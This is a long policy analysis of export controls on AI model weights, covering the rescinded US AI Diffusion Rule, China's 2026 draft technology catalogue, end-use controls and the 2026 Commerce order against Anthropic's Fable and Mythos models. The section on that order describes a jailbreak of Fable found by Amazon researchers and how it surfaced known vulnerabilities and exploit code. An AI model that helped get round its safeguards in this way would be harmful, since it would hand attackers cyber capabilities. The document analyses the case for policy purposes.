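Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. An agency can't remove a regulation with a press release, although many people took the announcement as the end of the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, notes that one version of the release "announced" a rescission while another had only "initiated" one.

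Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule put exporters in an awkward position. In Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), Felice Laird, a compliance consultant and former Commerce official, said she would still advise people to follow the rules as published. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind "portions" of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

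BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its rule on foreign companies' remote use of American chips. The new rule confirms that BIS never enforced the old one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, although it kept some of the provisions on chips.

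The entry was therefore in the regulations for 22 months without anyone having to apply for a license under it, so there is no record of how many exports it would have stopped or how companies would have handled its ambiguities. Unpublished weights are now probably back in EAR99, the category for unlisted items.

### What a list would need in order to cover open weights

Even if BIS brought back 4E091 without its exemption for published models, § 734.7 would prevent the entry from controlling open weights. Listing open weights would require four changes to American law, and an international agreement if supporters wanted other countries to follow. BIS could probably make all four changes alone. In 2025 it relied on its powers under ECRA to maintain the control list, require licenses and take other necessary actions that the law doesn't prohibit. ECRA also let it skip the usual notice-and-comment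 period.

The published exclusion would have to be narrower. The gun-file exception in § 734.7(c) is a convenient model because it names particular list entries (eCFR), and a similar exception could name an entry for weights. BIS added the gun-file exception in 2020 by an ordinary rule, on national security and foreign policy grounds, without a new statute. But acting without Congress doesn't guarantee speed, since a court injunction delayed the change until May 2021 (BIS, 2021). A rule on weights would probably end up in court too. A statute might help against a claim that BIS had exceeded its powers, but not against a First Amendment claim.

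BIS would also have to make public posting a controlled act. The general definition of an export requires an actual shipment or transmission, so a developer could argue that it exports nothing until someone abroad downloads the file. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reports that BIS has long interpreted "export" to include making software available for download abroad. BIS already has explicit wording for encryption software, which it could extend to weights. It rewrote its definitions for electronic transfers by its own rule in 2016. The new text should specify who needs the license when a developer uploads a file, a website hosts it and volunteers copy it to other sites.

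In the 2025 rule, BIS described AI models as "software programs" but listed their weights as technology. BIS can choose either category, and its choice affects foreign staff and could also affect whether the control survives a free-speech challenge. The regulations control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it contains, and they treat it like a physical commodity. That reasoning would suit weights, since people download them to run them and hardly anyone can read them. It would be harder to apply to weights listed as technology, which the regulations define as a kind of information. Classifying weights as software would probably make the control easier to defend.

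A rule for copies would be the hardest to write. The 2025 entry left published weights uncontrolled, so it also exempted models derived from them, up to the allowance. If BIS required a license to post a model and someone posted it without one, people would soon share fine-tuned versions and compressed ones, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. BIS could provide that any copy made from controlled weights stays controlled, as its 2025 provision on foreign-made models already did for later fine-tuning and compression.

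Distilled copies are harder to regulate because no weights pass from one model to the other. The 2025 test for synthetic data ignores published data, so if someone posted a few million of a controlled model's answers online, anyone could train on them and count only their own operations. BIS has the power to remove this exception, but it is far from clear how anyone would comply, because a developer who downloads a dataset often can't tell which model generated it and would then need a license without knowing it.

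None of this strictly requires Congress, but a statute would give companies more reason to build compliance programs, because a control created by rule may disappear after the next election. One administration added 4E091 in its last days in office, and the next announced within four months that it would not enforce the entry.

Neither BIS nor Congress can secure an international agreement. The United States can list weights by itself, as it did in 2025, but its allies' lists and public-domain exceptions largely follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. Any member, including Russia, can block a new entry or a change to the shared exception. Western governments have imposed heavy export controls on Russia since 2022, so it has little reason to help them design another. Even agreed changes take time. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018)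 applied the changes members agreed in 2017 to the American list only in October 2018.

A smaller group of allies could adopt matching entries in their own laws without going through Wassenaar, but each would also have to narrow its own exception for published material. Washington could instead rely on its claim over weights trained on chips subject to its rules. If BIS revived that claim and also narrowed the published exclusion, a French developer using such chips might need an American license to post its own model from Paris. Allied governments protested the 2025 rule even though it exempted open weights, and they would probably object more strongly to this change. Neither approach would bind China, which doesn't belong to Wassenaar and whose laboratories publish many of the most popular open models.

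## Listing model weights in China's draft of 2026

China proposed its own list entries for AI models a month before BIS removed 4E091. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued *Announcement No. 48* (2026), a plan to add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Twenty-three are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

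One of the draft's tests for large models uses the same threshold as the American rule, 10^26 training operations. The main difference is that a company would need a license to publish the weights of a powerful new model, whereas BIS did not control published weights. The Commerce Ministry promises to grant these licenses almost automatically.

### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

The catalogue entries are a draft and are not binding until a final catalogue takes effect. The ministries took comments until November 15 on which technologies to include, where to set the numerical thresholds and how to apply the controls.

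The announcement also created a duty to register, which began the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer ownership of any technology in the draft to someone abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign party. The ministry can also notify companies that they must register in other situations, a power a little like BIS's "is informed" letters. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty also covers unfinished exports, so a company that signed a licensing deal in September but had not yet handed over the model would have had to register. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, who points out that the duty applies to investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary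 technology transfers.

To register, exporters only have to state who is exporting, who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly what it is worth. The announcement includes no step for official approval. In practice, registration may work more like permission. On October 22, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights," according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). That wording suggests the companies needed approval, though the account may have put it loosely, and neither company immediately commented. A cautious laboratory that read the post would probably wait to hear from the ministry before releasing anything.

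### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a license to export restricted ones, and can freely export anything not on the list. The ministries propose to prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26.

Two of the prohibited entries cover AI systems because of their training data or intended users. Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) says one entry covers large models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services. The other covers high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. "Core data" is the most sensitive tier in China's data-security law, and a model trained on the next tier down, "important data," would be restricted whatever its size. A company can apply these data tests without measuring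 its model's capabilities, but it needs good records of the training data.

Other entries are defined by what the technology does. According to CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the prohibited list includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministry did not explain in these answers how the two entries apply to a general-purpose model. Any model that is good at programming can help find vulnerabilities, and with its safeguards removed it can probably write malicious code too. The natural reading of the first entry covers only tools built for that purpose, but officials who read it broadly could prohibit the export of a strong coding model that its developer regards as an ordinary product.

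The agent entries use measured performance. An agent, here, is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *No More Running: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the criteria. Any one of these would make agent technology restricted:

- It can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 percent success on the subtasks.
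- It can run at least 60 agents together, finishing within twice the time a single agent would take and agreeing at least 85 percent of the time.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90 percent of the time and combining three or more with 90 percent success.

Whether a model meets these numbers depends partly on which tasks the company chooses, because easy tasks will give higher scores than hard ones. The planning threshold is also lower than it sounds, since an agent with an independent 90 percent chance of success on each of 20 subtasks will complete the whole chain only about 12 percent of the time.

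### Three tests for a large model

Apart from the data rules, the draft restricts a large model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the global top ten for capabilities at the time of export.

Rong applies the tests to several Chinese models. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from Baidu, is restricted because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, too few for the size test, but Rong puts it in the global top ten, so it would be restricted if DeepSeek had not already published the weights.

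A developer can plan a model's size and compute but not its rank, which depends on what rivals release. A model that ranks eighth in June may rank twelfth in September, and would then need no license if it is under the other two limits. The ranking test therefore loosens automatically as other models improve. The compute and size limits stay the same until someone changes them, though the Commerce Ministry says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

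### Which acts count as exports

The ministry's general criterion is whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a bank in Malaysia wants to use ERNIE 5.0. If the bank sends questions to Baidu's servers in China through a website, an app or a programming interface, Baidu has not exported the model and needs no license. Installing the model on the bank's own servers is an export and requires a license. If a Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, that is also an export, but the ministry considers the risk fairly controllable and says an automatic license may be available. The control does not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

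The ministries are concerned with the weights and the rights to them, and much less with who can query the model. BIS reached a similar result in its opinions on cloud computing. China's approach also protects a large business, since people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the draft (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

### The first release of a new model

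Two provisions deal with open releases. The first excludes from the catalogue any technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means. The second gives companies that are about to open-source an AI technology automatic licensing, which the ministry says will "basically" let them file and export at once. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) draws the same distinction between models that companies have already released and ones they release in future.

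Under the Chinese draft, the first release of a restricted model requires a license, and the weights are exempt after that. American law doesn't separate the two, so posting a file is enough to free it from control. The Chinese draft mostly avoids this outcome by treating the release itself as an export.

How much this matters depends on what "automatic" means. If officials must issue the license to anyone who files, the government gets advance notice of each major release but no veto. But the word "basically" gives officials some discretion, and they could delay a release by asking for more information. Automatic licensing also would not apply to prohibited technologies, which cannot be licensed. A company presumably could not post a model trained on core data, even if the model were harmless.

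The registration form also poses a practical difficulty because it calls for a recipient, and a public download has no particular recipient. Officials can easily accept "the public" as an answer, but then they learn little about who will use the model. They would learn much more from a form for a sale to one foreign company.

The exemption also has a loophole. As worded, it excludes technology that is already public from the catalogue, even if the release was unlawful. If a company posted restricted weights without a license, the government could punish the company, but the catalogue might no longer cover the weights. Someone in China who then sent a copy abroad could argue that the technology was already public. Closing the loophole would accomplish little, since foreign users would already have copies.

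Until a final catalogue takes effect, companies only have to register. The announcement does not name open-sourcing as something that requires registration. But an open-weight license lets people abroad use the technology, so posting weights probably counts as licensing for use abroad. The reported registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest the government sees it that way.

### Kimi K3 as an example

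Kimi K3, with its reported 2.8 trillion parameters, comfortably meets the size test and may also meet the compute test. Under the formula in the American rule, a model of that size would reach 10^26 operations after about 6 trillion tokens of training if it used every weight for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, and if K3 used a tenth, it would take about 60 trillion tokens. Meeting one test is enough, so Moonshot would not have to determine K3's training compute or look up its ranking.

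The draft requires nothing for K3's published weights because Moonshot posted them over the summer, so they were public by October. The table shows what Moonshot would have needed before and after posting the weights if the catalogue had been in force, as drafted, when the company introduced K3 on July 16.

| What Moonshot does | Before posting | After posting |
|---|---|---|
| Serves K3 from China by website, app or programming interface | No license | No license |
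| Runs K3 on its own cloud servers abroad | License, possibly automatic | No license |
| Installs K3 on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary license | No license |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Automatic license | No license |

As the last two rows show, Moonshot would face a more demanding procedure for giving K3 to one foreign customer than for giving it to everyone, and it could avoid the harder procedure by publishing first. American law produces the same odd result through an old rule about published information, but the Chinese ministries chose it specifically for AI models. Their choice makes sense if they worry less about foreigners having the weights than about a foreign company getting something its competitors can't.

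*China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reports that Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users of K3 to buy commercial licenses. Under the usual software definition, a license with that condition is not open source, even if anyone can download the files. Rong nevertheless treats the open version of K3 as exempt, which is probably right because Chinese officials now use "open source" to include open weights. On a stricter reading of the term, Moonshot would lose the automatic license and need an ordinary one.

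The commercial licenses also count as licensing technology for use abroad, which is one of the registration triggers. If a foreign company pays only for permission to use weights that are already public, the exemption should cover the deal. But if Moonshot adds a private fine-tuned version of K3, that version is new technology with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the exemption does not cover it.

### What the government wants

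Before the draft came out, some analysts expected a crackdown. In July 2026, the Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as "moving to restrict how far its own open-source AI models can travel abroad." The hosts were responding to reports that the Commerce Ministry had discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, three of the country's main AI developers.

The draft turned out milder than that. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-sourcing, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists several good reasons to do so. Open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may send customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help startups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies that can't get enough chips to serve all their users, and they put pressure on the prices of American closed models. The draft promises automatic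 licenses for open releases, which suggests that the government doesn't want to stop them.

Rong thinks China is mostly trying to keep its companies from selling their best technology to foreign rivals, and is not much concerned about models that anyone can download. Manus, a startup that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The registration triggers fit this case closely, since they cover sales of technology, licenses to foreign users and changes of control.

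Trade politics may also have played a part. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist cited by China Money Network, saw the draft as a sign that the truce between China and the United States is fragile, and warned that Washington might retaliate. China's Commerce Ministry denies that the measure targets any country. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, says an export control is usually not a ban.

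The evidence suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue, at least for now. Webster is more cautious about the longer term. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable, and Webster argues that the government has not decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because China already monitors its internet closely and running the best models takes expensive hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to cause one.

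The draft would give officials a routine filing before each major release of weights. If they became worried about a model, they could stop making the license automatic without writing a new control. As Webster points out, the government could already stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, so the draft would not add that power.

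## Controlling the end use and the end user

The American entry and the Chinese draft both had to describe a model by its training compute, size or rank. An end-use control doesn't require such a description, because the government decides which users and purposes are unacceptable. In principle, officials don't have to know what the model can do. The same model can go to a hospital without a license but need one to go to a missile laboratory.

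Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the most important strategic risks of advanced AI come from use rather than possession. Reddie sees policymakers moving away from controls on weights and code, and toward deciding who may use a model and for what. Unlike a compute threshold, a rule about missile programs doesn't go out of date as models improve. But someone has to find out who the users are and what they want, and Reddie points out that this work falls to companies, whose commercial interests may conflict with the government's aims.

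### The existing rules

Part 744 of the EAR contains most of the American end-use controls. Its weapons rules require a license for any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one, if the exporter knows it will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. There are exceptions for some allied countries. Section 744.22 sets a similar rule for the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and for others who support their work.

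The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that BIS considers a threat. BIS sets a license requirement for each, usually covering everything subject to the EAR. An exporter only has to recognize a listed company, not guess what it intends, so listed companies have an incentive to buy through affiliates. In September 2025, BIS extended the requirements to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026.

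Section 744.6 restricts people instead of items. It bars American citizens, residents and companies from knowingly supporting the weapons programs and military intelligence services that these rules cover. This is probably the most useful part of Part 744 for open weights, because it still applies after the weights are published.

On May 13, 2025, the day Commerce announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued guidance on how these rules apply to training AI models. A company may need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model is for weapons or military intelligence. Americans who help with the training may need a license too. It is hard for a chip seller to know how a model will be used. Even if a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model with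 no military purpose, the Chinese military can still use it later.

Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, the European Union's catch-all control, an exporter needs authorization for an unlisted item if its national authority says the item is, or may be, intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorization. If the EU's public-domain exception lifts only the list-based control, an authority could try to use Article 4 to stop a European developer from uploading weights. It would have to argue that a file offered to everyone "may be intended" for a weapons program, but that is probably true of any capable model, so it proves little.

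### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access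 without warning or contractual remedy. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. It also notes that a Chinese laboratory released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send confidentially and which takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such letters suit products that worry officials but do not yet have a control list entry.

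Bloomberg published the letter, revealing that Commerce had cited both the military intelligence rule (§ 744.22) and an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that § 744.22 was an odd choice. That section concerns a few countries' military intelligence, but the order applied to nearly everyone in the world who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. Commerce also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

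Section 744.22 lets BIS act against an unacceptable risk of diversion. Commerce could have argued that Chinese or Russian intelligence officers would sign up posing as Canadians, and that only a ban on all foreigners would keep them out. That argument would explain the order's breadth fairly well, but not why it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

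A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found one for Fable, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable was the same model with more safeguards, a jailbreak that removed them all would have given the public something like Mythos. The two sides disagreed about whether Amazon's technique came close to doing that.

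Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon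 report after Anthropic shared it, and said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose to consult. But the claim about other models is specific, much more so than Sacks's description, and anyone with the report could check it by giving the same code to GPT-5.5. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's demonstration showed almost nothing about the abilities that set Mythos apart.

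A worse jailbreak is still possible, and Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably eventually find a universal one, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Officials therefore had to judge how dangerous Fable might become in skilled hands from an example that weaker models could match. An end-use control was supposed to make this kind of judgment unnecessary, but officials had to make it to decide which company should get the letter.

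No agreed standard existed for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

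Without a standard, it is hard to tell a security decision from a political one. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the motive was political, but a confidential letter to one company gives outsiders little evidence to rule that out.

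### How the controls ended

Commerce relaxed the order on June 26. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that listed organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos without a license. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on Fable (Fortune, 2026).

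Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Miami Herald reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Their assessment makes the original order look less necessary. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

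Commerce got a fix and promises within 18 days, far faster than it could have written a list entry. This was possible because Anthropic could switch the model off, change its safeguards and switch it back on. Moonshot could not have done this with Kimi K3 once people had downloaded the weights.

Legion LegalTech, a startup that had built its litigation software on Fable, sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under ECRA. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so a court may never have reason to decide whether they were lawful.

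### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce's order depended on the unsettled legal question of what counts as the export. Commerce could have argued that it was the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model, and Rozenshtein considers all three.

The weights are the easiest to call controlled technology, but users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would reach only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and would make foreign talent harder to recruit. Companies have an established way to manage such risks, which the Just Security essay on model outputs describes. Universities and defense contractors use technology control plans to screen staff, log their access and audit the results.

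Some of a model's answers may be controlled technology, which the EAR defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building certain cyberattack tools might qualify. But most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items, and Commerce named two whole models in its order without identifying any such item. To justify banning every foreign user, it would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Just Security essay gives some support for a broad ban, since users can lie about where they are and classifying a single answer can take an expert hours. But these problems apply to every capable hosted model, and Commerce restricted only two.

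The Harvard essay expects Commerce to justify controls on access to a model by pointing to distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using on its models. The argument is that if people can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, letting them ask questions amounts to releasing the model.

The essay first replies with BIS's 2016 position that potential access is not a release. It then replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code. The first reply seems stronger, since object code has an explicit exclusion and hosted models have none. Commerce faces a further difficulty because a distilled model imitates the original's behavior with its own weights. Even a successful distiller never sees the weights that Anthropic trained, and a user who asks Fable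 to translate a letter is even further from receiving them.

Other legal powers aren't much better suited to this. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them exempts "informational materials," which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

On the whole, the law seems to be against Commerce. The department's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 treated cloud computing as a service. Rozenshtein finds the general legal framework plausible on its face but still thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Anthropic complied anyway, as most companies would. The penalties for violating export controls are severe, and a lawsuit would have taken longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

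### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled items, as well as for exports and transfers. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by a vote of 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed with its debate in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. In the debate, members talked mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips that they can't buy. One sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text doesn't limit the definition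 to those countries, so an official could also apply it to a Canadian.

The bill also isn't limited to chips. Fable's weights are an item on a server, and foreigners use them over the internet, so the bill would probably have given Commerce the authority it lacked in June. The sponsors' description of the gap is evidence that Commerce lacked that authority. But Representative Gabe Amo said current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which slightly supports the argument that the bill would only clarify an existing power.

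The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. In December, Senator Jim Banks urged colleagues to pass the annual defense bill, which contains export-control provisions from several senators. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) names some of those senators but doesn't list the Remote Access Security Act among the provisions.

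Even if it became law, the act would do little about open weights directly. It covers only items under American export jurisdiction, which published weights are not, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer isn't accessing anything remotely. The act could matter when someone runs the model on a rented computer.

### Why downloads are different

If a Chinese military intelligence institute tries to buy an American chip, the seller learns the buyer's name and address, can check them against the Entity List, and can ask what the chip is for. If the answers are suspicious, the seller can refuse the sale.

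Suppose that an engineer at the institute downloads an American model. The developer may have a record of the internet address and time of the download, but it has no record if the engineer gets the file from somebody else's copy. Under current law this doesn't matter, because most of Part 744 doesn't apply to published weights.

If BIS did bring published weights under the EAR, it would have to decide what a developer must know for an end-use or end-user control to apply. A developer can't identify everyone who downloads its model, but it can be nearly certain that a million downloads will include somebody from a prohibited organization. If that is enough, every popular release needs a license, which turns an end-use control into a control on publication. If the developer has to know about a particular download, the control will almost never apply. There may be a workable standard in between,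 but it is hard to think of one.

With physical goods, the government can often still control use after export. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips covers data centers that change customers long after the chips arrive. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions, which is a serious threat to a business that will want more chips. By contrast, an engineer who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer and can keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts.

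### Where a control could still apply

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints." A chokepoint here is a step that users can't easily avoid and that someone within the government's reach controls. At least four parties might control one: the site that hosts the files, the cloud company that runs them, the developer, and the firms that adapt models for customers.

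The government could require sites like Hugging Face to check who downloads a powerful model. Some developers already make users give their names and accept terms before downloading. A check would deter people who don't want their names on record and give investigators a starting point. But Anthropic couldn't establish its customers' nationality in real time, and a site offering free downloads usually knows less about its users. Anyone who passed the check could also post the file elsewhere, including on foreign sites with no checks. To prevent that, the developer would have to forbid redistribution. The weights would then no longer count as published under § 734.7, and Part 744 would apply to them without any change to the exclusion for published material. They would also no longer be open in the ordinary sense, since the developer would be choosing who could have them. If BIS wanted identity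 checks on models that people may freely pass on, it would have to narrow the exclusion and say how thorough a check must be.

Cloud providers are a more promising point of control, because the largest models need hardware that few people own and most users would have to rent. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Governments can regulate the chips even if the model running on them is public, and BIS has begun to do this. A January 2026 rule on selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires recipients to screen their customers and block remote access by parties prohibited under Part 744. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

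The new § 744.24, from November, requires a license to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of its measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. A data center whose only Chinese customer rented enough chips to run one copy of K3 would be far below it. The rule can hinder large training runs and services with many users, but a small team could still rent what it needs for a single project.

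To control open models through the cloud, BIS would need a much lower threshold or a rule about purpose. A rule about purpose would require providers to know what customers are doing, and many customers choose a provider because it promises not to monitor them. An earlier American proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models never took effect. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a House bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, under which providers could report suspected misuse voluntarily. None of these rules would cover a foreign provider using chips outside American jurisdiction, or someone running a smaller model at home.

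The government could also put developers of open models on the Entity List. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) wrote that the Trump administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies to protect investment in American models. Listing needs no new law, but it would have little effect on models that already exist, because the Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they get from it. If BIS listed Moonshot, Americans could still download K3, and Moonshot could still download any published American model. Moonshot would find it harder to buy American chips and software, which might delay its next model. Listing could therefore slow down or punish a developer, but it would do nothing about the people who use its models. To stop listed companies from downloading American weights, BIS would again have to narrow the published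 exclusion, and would then face the problems of identifying who is downloading.

Many organizations that download a model pay a firm to fine-tune it for their own use. The existing rules fit this arrangement quite well because the firm knows who the customer is and usually what it wants. If the firm delivers the fine-tuned weights privately, they are unpublished, so Part 744 and the Entity List apply to them even though the original model was public. If the firm is American, § 744.6 also forbids it from knowingly helping a weapons program or a covered military intelligence service.

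These rules cover only certain purposes and can reach only certain people. A criminal gang that wants a model for attacking hospitals may not fall under any of them. BIS could add new end uses for exported items, but it may restrict Americans' support only for the kinds of foreign activity listed in ECRA. Ordinary cybercrime is not on that list, so Congress would probably have to add it. A control on customization would do little to stop people from removing a model's safeguards, because that takes so little training that hardly anyone would need to hire a firm. It would matter more for specialized abilities that take scarce data and expertise to add, such as designing a particular class of weapon. Even then, it would affect only customers who could neither do the work themselves nor find a firm abroad to do it.

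## Requiring a license to publish weights

Once people can download a model's weights, the developer can't see who has them, which weakens every end-use control. Supporters of licensing would therefore require developers to get the government's permission, or at least pass a test, before posting the weights of a sufficiently capable model.

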